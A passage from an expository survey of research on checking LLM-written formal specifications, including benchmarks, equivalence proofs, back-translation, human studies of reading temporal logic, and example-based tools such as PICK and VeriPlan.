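| GLM-5.1 | 21.5% | 24.8% |

The gap between the columns is largest for GPT-5.3-Codex, which often wrote specifications that allowed too much. The last three LLMs lost many points because their specifications didn't compile. Misunderstanding the problem usually wasn't why GPT-5.3-Codex failed. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems for which it had written a faulty specification, and it had written a correct Python program for 153 of them. All six LLMs are older than the best ones of late 2026, and each had a budget of $2.50 and 75 minutes per problem.

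*How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower scores on the simpler HumanEval problems, from 28% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview down to 1% for DeepSeek-V3.1. In this test, an LLM had to prove in the proof assistant Rocq that the specification accepted each right answer, of which there were 756 per problem on average. The best of the six LLMs tested at writing these proofs completed them for only 50 of the 164 specifications that human experts had written. A good specification could therefore fail because the LLM could not complete the proofs. Agarwal and colleagues avoided most of this difficulty by compiling the specification into ordinary code and running it when Verus could not decide whether the specification accepted an example.

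Faults in the testing software can hide an LLM's ability even more completely. Nair and colleagues had GPT-5.6 write Lean specifications for 350 tasks, using four set-ups. They had results from tests on examples for only one of their two task collections, VERINA. Of the 756 VERINA attempts, 185 passed and 469 failed, but 357 of the failures involved errors in the testing software, and the other 112 gave too little evidence to identify a mistake. We therefore can't tell from these results how often GPT-5.6 misstated a task, and a low score needs inspection before anyone blames the specification.

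Even so, example-based grading is becoming standard. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) describes another benchmark, whose main set of 946 problems comes with correct cases and with altered cases that a correct specification must reject.

### Proof of equivalence to a reference

Testing a specification on examples checks only some inputs. If an expert has already written a specification for the same task, proving the new one equivalent to it covers every input. The Lean benchmark CLEVER uses this method on 161 problems adapted from HumanEval. The LLM reads a description and writes a specification without seeing the expert's. It must then prove that the two are equivalent, write a program, and prove that the program meets the expert's specification. In CLEVER's original evaluation, no system completed all the stages for more than one problem.

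Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, ran three newer agents on CLEVER and found that much of the difficulty came from the references. They judged 80 of the 161 references to be wrong, and CLEVER's authors reviewed and accepted every finding. One faulty reference, which Nair and colleagues also describe, concerns the area of a triangle. Its conditions are grouped so that it restricts the result only when the base is 0, so it would accept an area of 999 for a base of 2 and a height of 3. GPT-5.6's specification correctly required half the product of base and height, so it could not be equivalent to the reference.

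For the agents' first attempts, Sosso and colleagues counted both how many specifications were equivalent to the reference and how many were a valid reading of the description:

| Agent's LLM | Valid reading | Proved equivalent to the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 147 of 161 | 59 of 161 |
| GPT-5.4 | 136 of 161 | 49 of 161 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 121 of 161 | 34 of 161 |

The agents themselves judged which readings were valid, so the first column is less certain than the second. However, the researchers inspected Claude's judgements and found them reliable.

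Faulty references explain most, but not all, of the gap. For 13 problems, the reference was sound but the description also allowed other readings, and no agent ever matched the reference. The readings most often differed on where the range of valid inputs ends. Telling the agents more about the expected style barely helped. When Sosso and colleagues asked Claude to write a specification for every acceptable reading of 105 problems, only 15 of the 290 specifications were equivalent to the reference.

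CLEVER's definition of equivalence had a loophole as well. If $P(f,x)$ and $Q(f,x)$ mean that program $f$ behaves acceptably on input $x$ according to each specification, the LLM had to prove

$$\forall f:\ \big(\forall x:\ P(f,x)\big) \leftrightarrow \big(\forall x:\ Q(f,x)\big)$$

If no program can satisfy either specification, both sides of the equivalence are false for every $f$, so the equivalence is true however much the specifications differ. Claude proved two equivalences that were vacuous in this way. Comparing the specifications at each input separately, with $\forall f, x:\ P(f,x) \leftrightarrow Q(f,x)$, prevents this.

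Proofs about programs also do not reliably expose a flawed reference. Claude proved a program correct against 34 of the flawed references, more often when the flaw made the reference too weak. Comparing specifications revealed most of the errors, and 48 of the 80 were mistakes in using Lean, such as writing "and" instead of "if … then".

*VerusEval* indicates how much checking against a reference adds to checking against examples. Among LLM-written specifications that verified and passed every available example, Verus proved 63% equivalent to their references. Some of the other 37% may also be equivalent, because a failed proof attempt doesn't establish a difference. Wang, Jiang and colleagues use the direction in which the proof fails as a clue to where a fault may lie. If the new specification provably implies the reference but the reverse proof fails, the new one may be too strict or the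 reference may be incomplete. They reviewed 61 suspicious references out of 762 and judged 36 probably defective. After one of these was repaired, 10 of the 11 specifications that had failed against it were equivalent to it.

### Translation back into plain language

Most users don't have a reference specification, but a tester can compare the formal specification with the user's request by having an LLM translate it back into plain language. The first postcondition for the maximum would become "the result is at least as large as every number in the list". The missing condition is fairly easy to notice when this is compared with "return the maximum of the list". The translating LLM should not have the request in its prompt, because it might repeat the request instead of describing the formula.

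Either step of this test can fail. The translator may hide the fault, for example by translating the weak postcondition as "the result is the largest number". The comparison may also miss a difference, especially when the request is ambiguous. Lahiri gives the example of removing duplicates from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]. One user might want [1, 2, 3, 4], while another wants [1, 3, 4], which leaves out any number that appeared twice. "The result contains no duplicates" seems to match the request in both cases, so the comparison would pass whichever meaning the formula had.

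*VerusEval* mentions Clover, a tool that looks for inconsistencies among a program, its plain-language description and its formal annotations. LLM judges that directly compare a specification with a request do much the same task, with mixed results. When Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-5.3-Codex to judge its own specifications, it approved 49 of 191 that a concrete example had shown to be wrong. In *VerusEval*, an LLM judge gave verified specifications an average of 0.93 out of 1 for consistency with the program, but only 0.78 when it could compare them with the reference. Neither experiment included a translation step, which might help by making the judge look at what the formula requires.

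### Agreement among independent specifications

Several LLMs can also write specifications for the same request, which can then be compared. A solver can look for an input and output that one specification accepts and another rejects, and the user can decide whether that output is correct. Lahiri describes a system called TiCoder that does something similar with candidate programs. For a request to find the shared elements of two lists, TiCoder shows the user the lists [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] with the output [2, 2]. If the user says the output is wrong, TiCoder discards the programs that keep repeats.

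Agreement between specifications is weaker evidence. In the CLEVER audit, agents occasionally proved their own specification equivalent to a flawed reference. In every such case, the agent had made the same mistake as the human author, used the same faulty helper function, or written a specification that no program could satisfy. LLMs that learn from similar text can be expected to share some misreadings with each other too. The agents did agree well when they looked for errors. Between them, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 found a fault in 77 of the 81 problems that the audit had marked as faulty using Claude's results. These results don't establish how often matching specifications are right.

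### Specifications that copy a program's mistake

A specification is hardest to keep independent of a program when the LLM writing it can see that program. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave LLMs 903 faulty C programs that people had written for programming contests, each with the requirement it was meant to meet. They asked for a formal specification of each program without mentioning that the program was wrong. A faithful specification should make verification fail, so a passed check always counted against the specification.

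| LLM | Well-formed specifications | Matched the requirement | Failed the check but wrong | Passed by describing the faulty behaviour | Passed because too weak | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 490 | 222 | 103 | 48 | 35 | 82 |
| GPT-5.5 | 727 | 235 | 156 | 27 | 6 | 303 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 513 | 219 | 109 | 36 | 33 | 116 |

Each LLM produced a faithful specification for only about a quarter of the 903 programs. Among the specifications that passed, more described the faulty behaviour than were merely weak. The researchers classified each specification by running it on up to 40 test cases, and these classifications agreed only moderately with those of human reviewers. GPT-5.5's specifications were often too complex for this method, so its true score may be higher. The LLMs also had to answer without a reasoning phase.

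A companion experiment with 500 correct programs suggests why LLMs follow the code. GPT-5.5 produced 183 specifications that verified when it saw only the program, but 126 when it also saw the requirement. In one task, the requirement defined a shape step by step, and the program calculated its number of cells as $2n(n-1)+1$. The specification that restated this formula verified at once. The one that followed the step-by-step definition may have been more faithful to the requirement, but the solvers could not complete the proof. Selecting specifications by whether they verify therefore tends to favour those that restate the program, and these can't reveal its bugs.

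Wang, Chen and colleagues tried to counter this by having the LLM work out the expected behaviour from the requirement before it saw the code. The LLM then revised the specification in response to verification results, and a second LLM could approve a specification even though verification had failed. Over the rounds of revision, the number of faithful specifications rose from 220 to 291 for GPT-5.4-mini and from 204 to 257 for DeepSeek-v4-pro, but fell from 256 to 251 for GPT-5.5.

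### Deriving constraints from a goal

The tests so far judge a finished specification. Two projects from 2026 use similar evidence earlier, to work out which constraints a goal requires.

*Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents VeriSpecGen, which uses an LLM to split a request into small requirements, each about a single property. For example, "find the most frequent element" is split into requirements that the list isn't empty, that no element occurs more often than the result, and that ties follow a rule. The LLM then invents examples for each requirement, including wrong outputs and invalid inputs. The system runs a program to get the right outputs and records which requirement each example tests.

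The LLM then writes a Lean specification, and Lean tries to prove that it handles every example correctly. In the list [1, 2], for instance, both elements occur once. If the specification accepts the wrong element, the record links this failure to the rule for ties, and the LLM repairs only that clause. Once all the examples pass, the LLM looks for new ones that might break the specification. If it finds one, another round begins.

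On VERINA's own tests, which VeriSpecGen never saw, this raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 59.0% to 86.6%, and that of the open-weight Qwen3-Coder-30B from 29.3% to 50.3%. Versions with parts removed show how much the link to requirements matters:

| Method | Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 59.0% | 29.3% |
| The LLM judges and revises its own work | 72.2% | 27.0% |
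| Examples, but no separate requirements | 73.8% | 20.9% |
| Full system without the final search for failures | 81.0% | 48.9% |
| Full system | 86.6% | 50.3% |

Examples alone made the weaker LLM perform worse, apparently because it could not work out which part of the specification to change. A requirement that the first step omits will get no examples, and the final search also starts from the list of requirements. An LLM wrote the program that supplied the right outputs in these experiments, so the program could contain the same misreading of the request as the specification. An LLM also judges any example that Lean can't decide. VERINA's independent tests are therefore the best evidence that the method works.

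Rehan, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Neuro-symbolic Causal Rule Synthesis, Verification, and Evaluation*, aim more directly at an aligned constraint set, one whose rules are necessary for a goal and together sufficient for it. GPT-4o Mini proposes conditions for achieving the goal, merges overlapping ones, and translates each into logic. To test necessity, the model removes conditions and judges whether the goal is still achievable. To test sufficiency, it adds conditions until it judges that they guarantee the goal. A separate verification engine is meant to check that the rules are well formed, don't contradict existing rules, and preserve stated safety properties.

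The paper reports the first part of this process for two driving goals. For keeping a constant speed on a stretch of highway, GPT-4o Mini classified three conditions as necessary: an attentive driver in control, a legal speed, and enough friction. It classified these as sufficient if there were also either no obstacles or no sudden changes in traffic. Under the second option, a car could keep its speed with an obstacle in its lane. The other goal, merging into heavy traffic, needed four conditions. GPT-4o Mini classified only two of them as necessary when it assessed each separately, but all four when it removed them one at a time.

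The verification engine would not catch such mistakes, because a set of rules can be consistent and preserve every safety property without achieving the goal. The judgements of sufficiency also concern the plain-language conditions, not the formulas. The formula for "driver maintains control of the vehicle" is that a car doesn't collide if it has safe distances in front and behind and isn't changing lanes. The formula for "sufficient distance from other vehicles to merge safely" is that safe distances hold when traffic isn't dense. A car merging into heavy traffic normally changes lanes, and the traffic is dense, so both formulas would be satisfied vacuously, without constraining the car.

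As with the junction rules, a solver could prove sufficiency only if someone also stated the goal, and here the relevant domain knowledge, formally.

### An agenda for formalizing intent

Lahiri calls the translation of informal requests into checkable specifications "intent formalization" and wants it to become its own research field. A partial specification, such as a few tests, can be enough if it targets the points where a request is ambiguous, and a team can add contracts and proofs where a failure would be serious. In one study that Lahiri cites, LLM-written postconditions, which are also partial specifications, caught one in eight bugs in a collection of real bugs from large Java projects.

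The agenda includes better measures of a specification's quality, more expressive logics, and better ways for people and AI systems to work on specifications together. It also includes moving beyond benchmark problems, since almost all the results above concern single functions from programming exercises. Real software consists of many parts that keep changing, so researchers also need specifications that still fit together after each change.

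Better measures will be hard to build because the evidence used to check a specification can share its faults. In *VerusEval*, 22 specifications that Verus had proved equivalent to their references failed one of the other checks. For 17 of them, the fault was a precondition that excluded every input or a postcondition that allowed every output, and their references had the same fault. The study's examples would not have been an independent check either, because the researchers used the same references to decide which answers were right. Similarly, someone who asks for the maximum of a list and never thinks about empty lists will probably overlook them in their examples, their reference and their reading of a translation.

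Testers can reduce this risk by getting evidence from people who have a reason to look for mistakes. Competitors wrote the Codeforces hacks, for example, to break programs that had passed the official tests. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, the hacks exposed specification faults that the official tests had missed.

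## What people can and cannot correct

Even when a specification has passed every test, someone has to decide whether it is the one they wanted. *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) argues that this is manageable because a verifier can check the answer, leaving people to check only the question. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is hundreds of pages long and most people couldn't audit it, but the statement is short. If the proof is in Lean, the kernel checks it, and people only have to confirm that the Lean statement expresses the theorem.

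Miranda accepts that a wrong statement with a valid proof is worse than no proof, and that the reader has to understand the statement, its definitions and its assumptions. The argument still depends on the unstated premise that people who read a formal statement can tell whether it is right. Fermat's theorem is a favourable case because mathematicians have long agreed on what it means. Engineers checking the specification of a new controller have no such agreed meaning to compare it with. They also have to foresee what every system that satisfies the specification might do, which is harder than confirming what the specification means.

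### Judging constraints by reading them

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, tested whether people can do this. STL is signal temporal logic, which adds time limits and numerical thresholds to operators such as "always" and "eventually". Each case showed the starting position of a simple capture-the-flag game on a grid, with constraints on how the blue team could move. Participants had to choose one of three answers:

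- The constraints are valid, because every plan that satisfies them wins the game for blue.
- They are invalid, because no plan can satisfy them.
- They are invalid, because some plan that satisfies them loses.

A set of constraints is valid here if it is aligned and at least one plan can satisfy it. To win, blue had to stay away from the red players, who never moved, and bring the flag home.

The 62 participants were volunteers from the general public and formal methods research groups. After a tutorial and practice questions, each judged 30 of the 60 cases and earned a small bonus for every right answer. They averaged 45% correct, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the 60 cases were valid, so a participant who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

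Participants were biased towards approval. Most of their judgments were right when the constraints were valid, but most were wrong when the constraints allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people stopped once they found one winning plan, instead of considering every plan the constraints allowed.

Translating the symbols into English or drawing the constraints as a decision tree made no significant difference, although participants preferred the English. Familiarity with formal methods helped a little (the rank correlation with score was 0.28). But the 13 participants who knew the field well were very confident both when they were right and when they were wrong. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that claimed temporal logic was interpretable to people, and none had tested the claim on anyone but its own authors.

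Siu and four other researchers from the same laboratory then tried to teach people to do better. Their follow-up, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), gave 55 people a similar game with only two answers, valid or invalid. To answer "valid", some participants first had to draw three plans that satisfied the constraints and won; to answer "invalid", they had to draw one that satisfied the constraints and lost. For one group, software rejected any plan that broke the constraints.

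| Condition | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No drawing | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing, with software checking each plan | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not significant. Guessing would score 50%, and the averages leave out eight people who gave up. The overall accuracy of 65% is not clearly an improvement on the earlier 45%, because this study offered fewer answers to choose from.

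The drawing exercise may have failed to help because three winning plans don't show that every permitted plan wins. When the constraints were invalid, participants who answered wrongly were more likely to have drawn plans that obeyed the constraints. They had understood the constraints well enough to follow them but had not found a permitted plan that loses. One participant described a better method, imagining that the robot was trying to get caught and checking whether the constraints would stop it.

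These experiments are a severe test of Miranda's premise. Most participants were new to formal logic and had no solver to help them, and even experts don't usually check specifications by hand. But the results show that a person's approval is weak evidence, especially when it comes from reading alone. They also make favourable ratings hard to interpret. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students trained in a specification language for C programs rated LLM-written specifications about as highly as the reference ones on how well they explained the programs and captured their purpose. The study did not test whether the students would have noticed a wrong specification.

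### Recurring misunderstandings

*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) catalogues common misreadings of linear temporal logic (LTL), which uses the operators $\mathbf{G}$ ("always"), $\mathbf{F}$ ("now or later") and $\mathbf{X}$ ("at the next step"). The team first had 90 students invent and answer questions, then gave the most revealing ones to two later classes and to 29 researchers who had used LTL.

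Reading formulas was easier than writing them. The students mistranslated 23–24% of formulas into English and 47% of English sentences into formulas. The researchers mistranslated 15% and 28%. This partly supports Miranda, since people whose LLM writes the formulas only have to read them. However, the formulas were short, and a 15% error rate among researchers is still high. The questions were also a selection of tricky ones, so everyday formulas may cause fewer errors.

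The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out "always". Suppose a panel has red and blue lights, and whenever red is on, blue must come on then or later. The right formula is $\mathbf{G}(r \to \mathbf{F}\,b)$, where $\mathbf{G}$ means "always". Without the $\mathbf{G}$, the requirement applies only if red is on at the first moment, so a panel whose red light is off at the start satisfies the formula whatever happens afterwards.

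People also often misread $x\,\mathbf{U}\,y$ ("$x$ until $y$"), which requires $y$ to happen eventually. Half of one class thought the formula could hold even if $y$ never happened. A designer with this belief might read "the barrier stays down until the train has passed" and not realise that the formula also requires a train to pass eventually.

A third mistake came up when people had to say that the red light is on in exactly one state. Fifteen students and some of the researchers wrote a formula like

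$$\mathbf{F}(r \wedge \mathbf{X}\,\mathbf{G}\,\neg r)$$

This formula requires red to be on at some point and off forever after. They apparently took "at some point" to mean the first time red comes on, but the formula allows red to come on any number of times before that point. A correct version is $\neg r\ \mathbf{U}\ (r \wedge \mathbf{X}\,\mathbf{G}\,\neg r)$, which keeps red off until its only appearance.

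A model checker may not expose such mistakes. Greenman and colleagues point out that if the system and the formula are wrong in the same way, the checker produces no counterexample for the user to learn from.

### Asking about behaviour instead of formulas

People who can't tell whether a formula is right may still recognise whether a particular behaviour is acceptable. *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026) presents PICK, a tool built on this idea. It works with regular expressions (patterns that describe sets of strings, such as valid dates), access-control policies and LTL.

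The user describes what they want, and one or more LLMs propose candidate specifications, usually about four. PICK groups candidates that mean the same thing. It then looks for examples that some of the remaining candidates accept and others reject, and shows the user two at a time. The user accepts or rejects each example, or answers "unsure", which has no effect.

When the user accepts an example, every candidate that also accepts it gets an upvote and every other candidate gets a downvote. When the user rejects an example, the candidates that accept it get a downvote, but the others get no upvote. A candidate therefore can't win just because the user disliked everything else. Two downvotes normally eliminate a candidate. In early trials, one downvote was enough, and many participants eliminated every candidate, apparently because of occasional mistakes.

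In one run, the user wanted a pattern for Unix file paths, and the LLM proposed four candidates, R1 to R4:

| Example | User's verdict | Candidates that accept it | Total downvotes (R1, R2, R3, R4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| `/a/a` | Accept | R1, R4 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| `../a/` | Accept | R2, R4 | 1, 1, 2, 0 |
| `/a` | Accept | R1, R4 | 1, 2, 3, 0 |
| `//` | Reject | R1 | 2, 2, 3, 0 |

Only R4 survived. The user never had to read a pattern.

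Sometimes no candidate survives. The user may have misjudged an example, the LLM may not have proposed a correct specification, or the user may want inconsistent things. In each case, accepting the LLM's first proposal would have been risky. The user can review their verdicts or reword the request. If they reword it, PICK applies the earlier verdicts to the new candidates.

### Three studies of PICK

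Prasad and colleagues tested PICK on paid online participants with programming experience. In the first two studies, one group of 50 chose a specification directly from a list, or said that none was right. Two other groups of 50 used PICK, one with the candidates visible and one without. The table gives the share of participants who reached the right result:

| Task | Chose from a list | PICK, candidates visible | PICK, candidates hidden |
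|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern: words made of a and b | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| Pattern: times | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Pattern: dates (no correct candidate) | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| Pattern: variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |
| Policy: accounting documents | 40% | 66% | 70% |
| Policy: grades | 46% | 68% | 66% |
| Policy: servers and firewalls | 46% | 60% | 64% |

Both PICK groups did significantly better on the words, dates and accounting tasks. Only one did on the times and grades tasks, and neither did on the other two. Seeing the candidates made no significant difference. Experience helped little among those who chose from a list, since none of the 13 who regularly used such patterns got both the words and the dates right.

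On the dates task, the correct answer was to reject all four candidates. One of them accepted any digits in the right places, including 99/99/9999. Only a quarter of the participants who chose from a list rejected all four, compared with about two thirds of those who used PICK.

PICK also seems to change what happens when people fail. In the policy study, its users were two to four times as likely as the others to end up with no policy. Those who chose from the list were more likely to end up with a wrong policy that resembled the right one. Having no policy is safer because the user knows there is a problem. Prasad and colleagues had not planned this comparison and present it only as something to investigate.

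The third study used three LTL tasks from earlier research, including the one about red being on exactly once. People trained in LTL had written the candidate formulas in that research, and some were wrong. Fifty participants who weren't assumed to know LTL used PICK with the formulas hidden. They were right in 56.0% of cases, compared with 43.3% and 44.0% for the trained people in two earlier studies. The clear advantage was on the "exactly once" task. But the comparison favours PICK, because the trained people had to write a formula, while PICK's users had a correct one among their candidates.

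Judging examples is easier than judging formulas, but it is still not easy. Even with PICK, about a third of participants got the wrong result in most tasks. They were unfamiliar with the tasks and had little at stake, so a user who needs the result may take more care.

### Why a few examples can be enough

A small invented case shows how quickly examples can narrow the choice. Someone asks for a freezer alarm that sounds if the door is open for a minute. The request leaves three things unclear:

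- Does closing the door briefly restart the count?
- Must the alarm work during a power cut?
- Does it stop when the door closes, or only when someone presses a button?

Each question has two answers, so there are $2 \times 2 \times 2 = 8$ candidate specifications. A tool can now show the user an example for each question. In one, the door is open for 40 seconds, closed for one second and open for another 40, and the alarm sounds. Four candidates accept this and four don't, so either verdict leaves four. An example with a power cut leaves two, and one in which the alarm stops as the door closes leaves one. In general, if every example splits the remaining candidates evenly, the number of answers needed to isolate one of $n$ candidates is about

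$$\log_2 n$$

If each answer halves the remaining candidates, the user needs three answers to isolate one of eight candidates and ten to isolate one of 1,024. Badly chosen examples can require many more. All eight candidates accept an example in which the door is open for ten minutes and the alarm sounds after one, so the user's verdict on it doesn't help choose between them. If each example eliminates only one candidate, isolating the last of the eight can take seven answers.

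Three answers are also enough only if all of them are correct. A user who judges each example correctly 90% of the time gets all three right only 73% of the time. PICK therefore collects more answers. In the LTL study, participants who reached the right formula typically needed 8 answers for three candidates, 16 for seven and 14 for nine.

The method fails if the right specification is missing and the examples don't reveal it. Suppose the freezer's owner also wants the alarm to stay silent while someone is loading food. None of the eight candidates mentions a person, so the examples generated from their differences don't include one either. Whatever the owner answers to the three questions, exactly one candidate survives, and it is wrong. When no candidate survives, the user learns that none was right, but a wrong candidate may survive because no example tested what it gets wrong. PICK reduces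 this risk by including examples that the LLM suggests and letting users write their own. It can also keep producing examples after only one candidate is left.

The specification language also has to support the search. To find an example that candidate $A$ accepts and $B$ rejects, PICK combines $A$ with the negation of $B$ and looks for something that satisfies both. The language must therefore allow negation and combination, and there must be a procedure that can tell whether two specifications are equivalent. SQL, the standard language for database queries, doesn't meet these conditions, because no procedure can decide in general whether one query's results always include another's. A tool called APEL still finds useful examples for many SQL queries. But its users had trouble judging some results even on small databases, because they had to work out sums from the tables themselves. The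 examples therefore also need to be small enough for people to judge.

### Tests from a language model

Examples can also come from the request alone, before anyone has written a specification. Cunha and Macedo had GPT-5 write examples as tests for 43 requirements, including the rule that only students can be enrolled in courses. Each test described a small situation that a correct specification should accept or reject. When the prompt included several worked examples, 96% of the tests were valid.

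They then ran the tests on thousands of wrong specifications that students had written over the years. For requirements where every test was valid, the share of wrong specifications that passed fell as the number of tests grew:

| Tests per requirement | Wrong specifications missed |
|---|---|
| 1 to accept, 1 to reject | 38.1% |
| 2 and 2 | 17.0% |
| 3 and 3 | 9.9% |
| 4 and 4 | 7.5% |
| 5 and 5 | 6.4% |

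Even the largest sets caught every mistake for only 5 of 35 requirements. For most requirements, two well-chosen tests of each kind would catch all the known mistakes, but choosing them requires knowing the mistakes in advance. PICK has an advantage in choosing tests because it can compare actual candidates.

GPT-5 also misread one rule the way many students did. The rule was that a professor cannot teach colleagues, where "colleagues" meant professors who teach a course together. The students took it to mean any other professor, and so did GPT-5 in all three runs.

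### Letting users relax the rules

*VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) lets people edit constraints on everyday plans, such as a week's schedule. The user describes the plan, and GPT-4 extracts rules and translates them into LTL. The system shows the rules in English, and the user confirms or corrects them and sets how strict each one is with a slider. A model checker then tests GPT-4's plan against the rules. If the plan fails, GPT-4 tries again, up to three attempts in all. After that, the user can change the rules.

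Users can reliably confirm a rule only if the English sentence they see matches it. One of VeriPlan's templates turns a dinner party on Wednesday at 6 p.m. into a rule that when it is Wednesday at 6 p.m., a dinner party happens *now or later*. A party on Friday would satisfy this rule, but a user who sees only the English sentence has no reason to object.

Twelve people tried VeriPlan with and without its various features. They rated the full system as more useful and satisfying than GPT-4 alone, and thought it produced better plans. The study did not measure whether the plans were right. Without the option to correct rules, five participants gave up after at most two attempts because they knew the rules were wrong.

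The sliders had a less predictable effect. A plan that breaks a rule set below 100% can still pass, and the model checker is less likely to test such a rule. Four participants said they couldn't tell what a given percentage would do and used trial and error. In one scenario, a counsellor had to move members of a family between hospital rooms, and a safety rule required an escort for everyone. One participant set that rule to 70% as a compromise. Relaxing a rule can be sensible when the rule is stricter than the goal requires, but it can also lower the guarantee level, and the model checker can't distinguish between these cases.

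### When refinement converges

Most specifications improve after people start using them. Someone accepts a model, notices an unwanted behaviour, adds a constraint to exclude it and checks again. Whether this loop ends with an aligned constraint set depends largely on how much each new constraint excludes.

Suppose the freezer alarm restarts its count whenever the door closes, and the food thaws because someone closed the door for one second every 50 seconds. The owner could add a rule that a one-second closure doesn't restart the count, but two-second closures would then cause the same problem, and a rule against those would still allow three-second ones. A rule that the count restarts only when the freezer is cold again would exclude all these cases, because it addresses why the closures were harmful.

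The loop can reach an aligned set if a limited number of such rules covers every kind of failure, someone notices each kind, and the rules leave at least one good model. Even then it may be slow. Let $p_i$ be the chance that a single use of the system exposes failure $i$, and suppose that a constraint removes each kind of failure as soon as it appears. After $n$ uses, the expected failure rate is

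$$\sum_i p_i\,(1-p_i)^n$$

if no use exposes more than one failure. Imagine ten common failures that each affect 1% of uses, and 1,000 rare ones that each affect one use in 100,000. The failure rate starts at 11%. After 1,000 uses it has dropped to about 1%, because the common failures have gone, but about 990 of the rare ones remain. After 100,000 uses it is still 0.37%.

If the worst failure is one of the rare ones, there is a 99% chance that it is still possible after the first 1,000 uses. In that case, the typical result has improved greatly but the guarantee level has not changed. The calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that people notice every failure and that no repair causes a new one.

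PICK's loop is easier to analyse because it starts with a finite list of candidate specifications. If the right one is on the list and the user's verdicts are correct, enough distinguishing examples will eliminate all the others. Keeping old verdicts as tests also helps in a longer project, because someone will notice if a new constraint undoes an earlier decision. Once a system is deployed, however, the next informative example may come from an accident.

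The people harmed by that accident are often not the ones who approved the constraints. In the hospital scenario, the counsellor sets the slider, but a family member would be left without an escort. Participants in the STL studies earned money for right answers and lost nothing for wrong ones, so the experiments don't show whether people would check more carefully if a mistake could harm them or someone else.

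A team that waits for complaints before correcting its constraints will also tend to loosen them. If a gradebook's access policy is too strict, a lecturer who can't enter grades will report it the same day. But a student who can change their own grades because the policy is too loose may have good reason to keep quiet.

People have to look for behaviour that would go unreported. Hurley and colleagues suggest using software to generate plans that only just satisfy a specification and show them to reviewers. They also suggest testing whether lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants are better at finding this behaviour than experts in logic, since they already look for cases where someone follows the rules but defeats their purpose.
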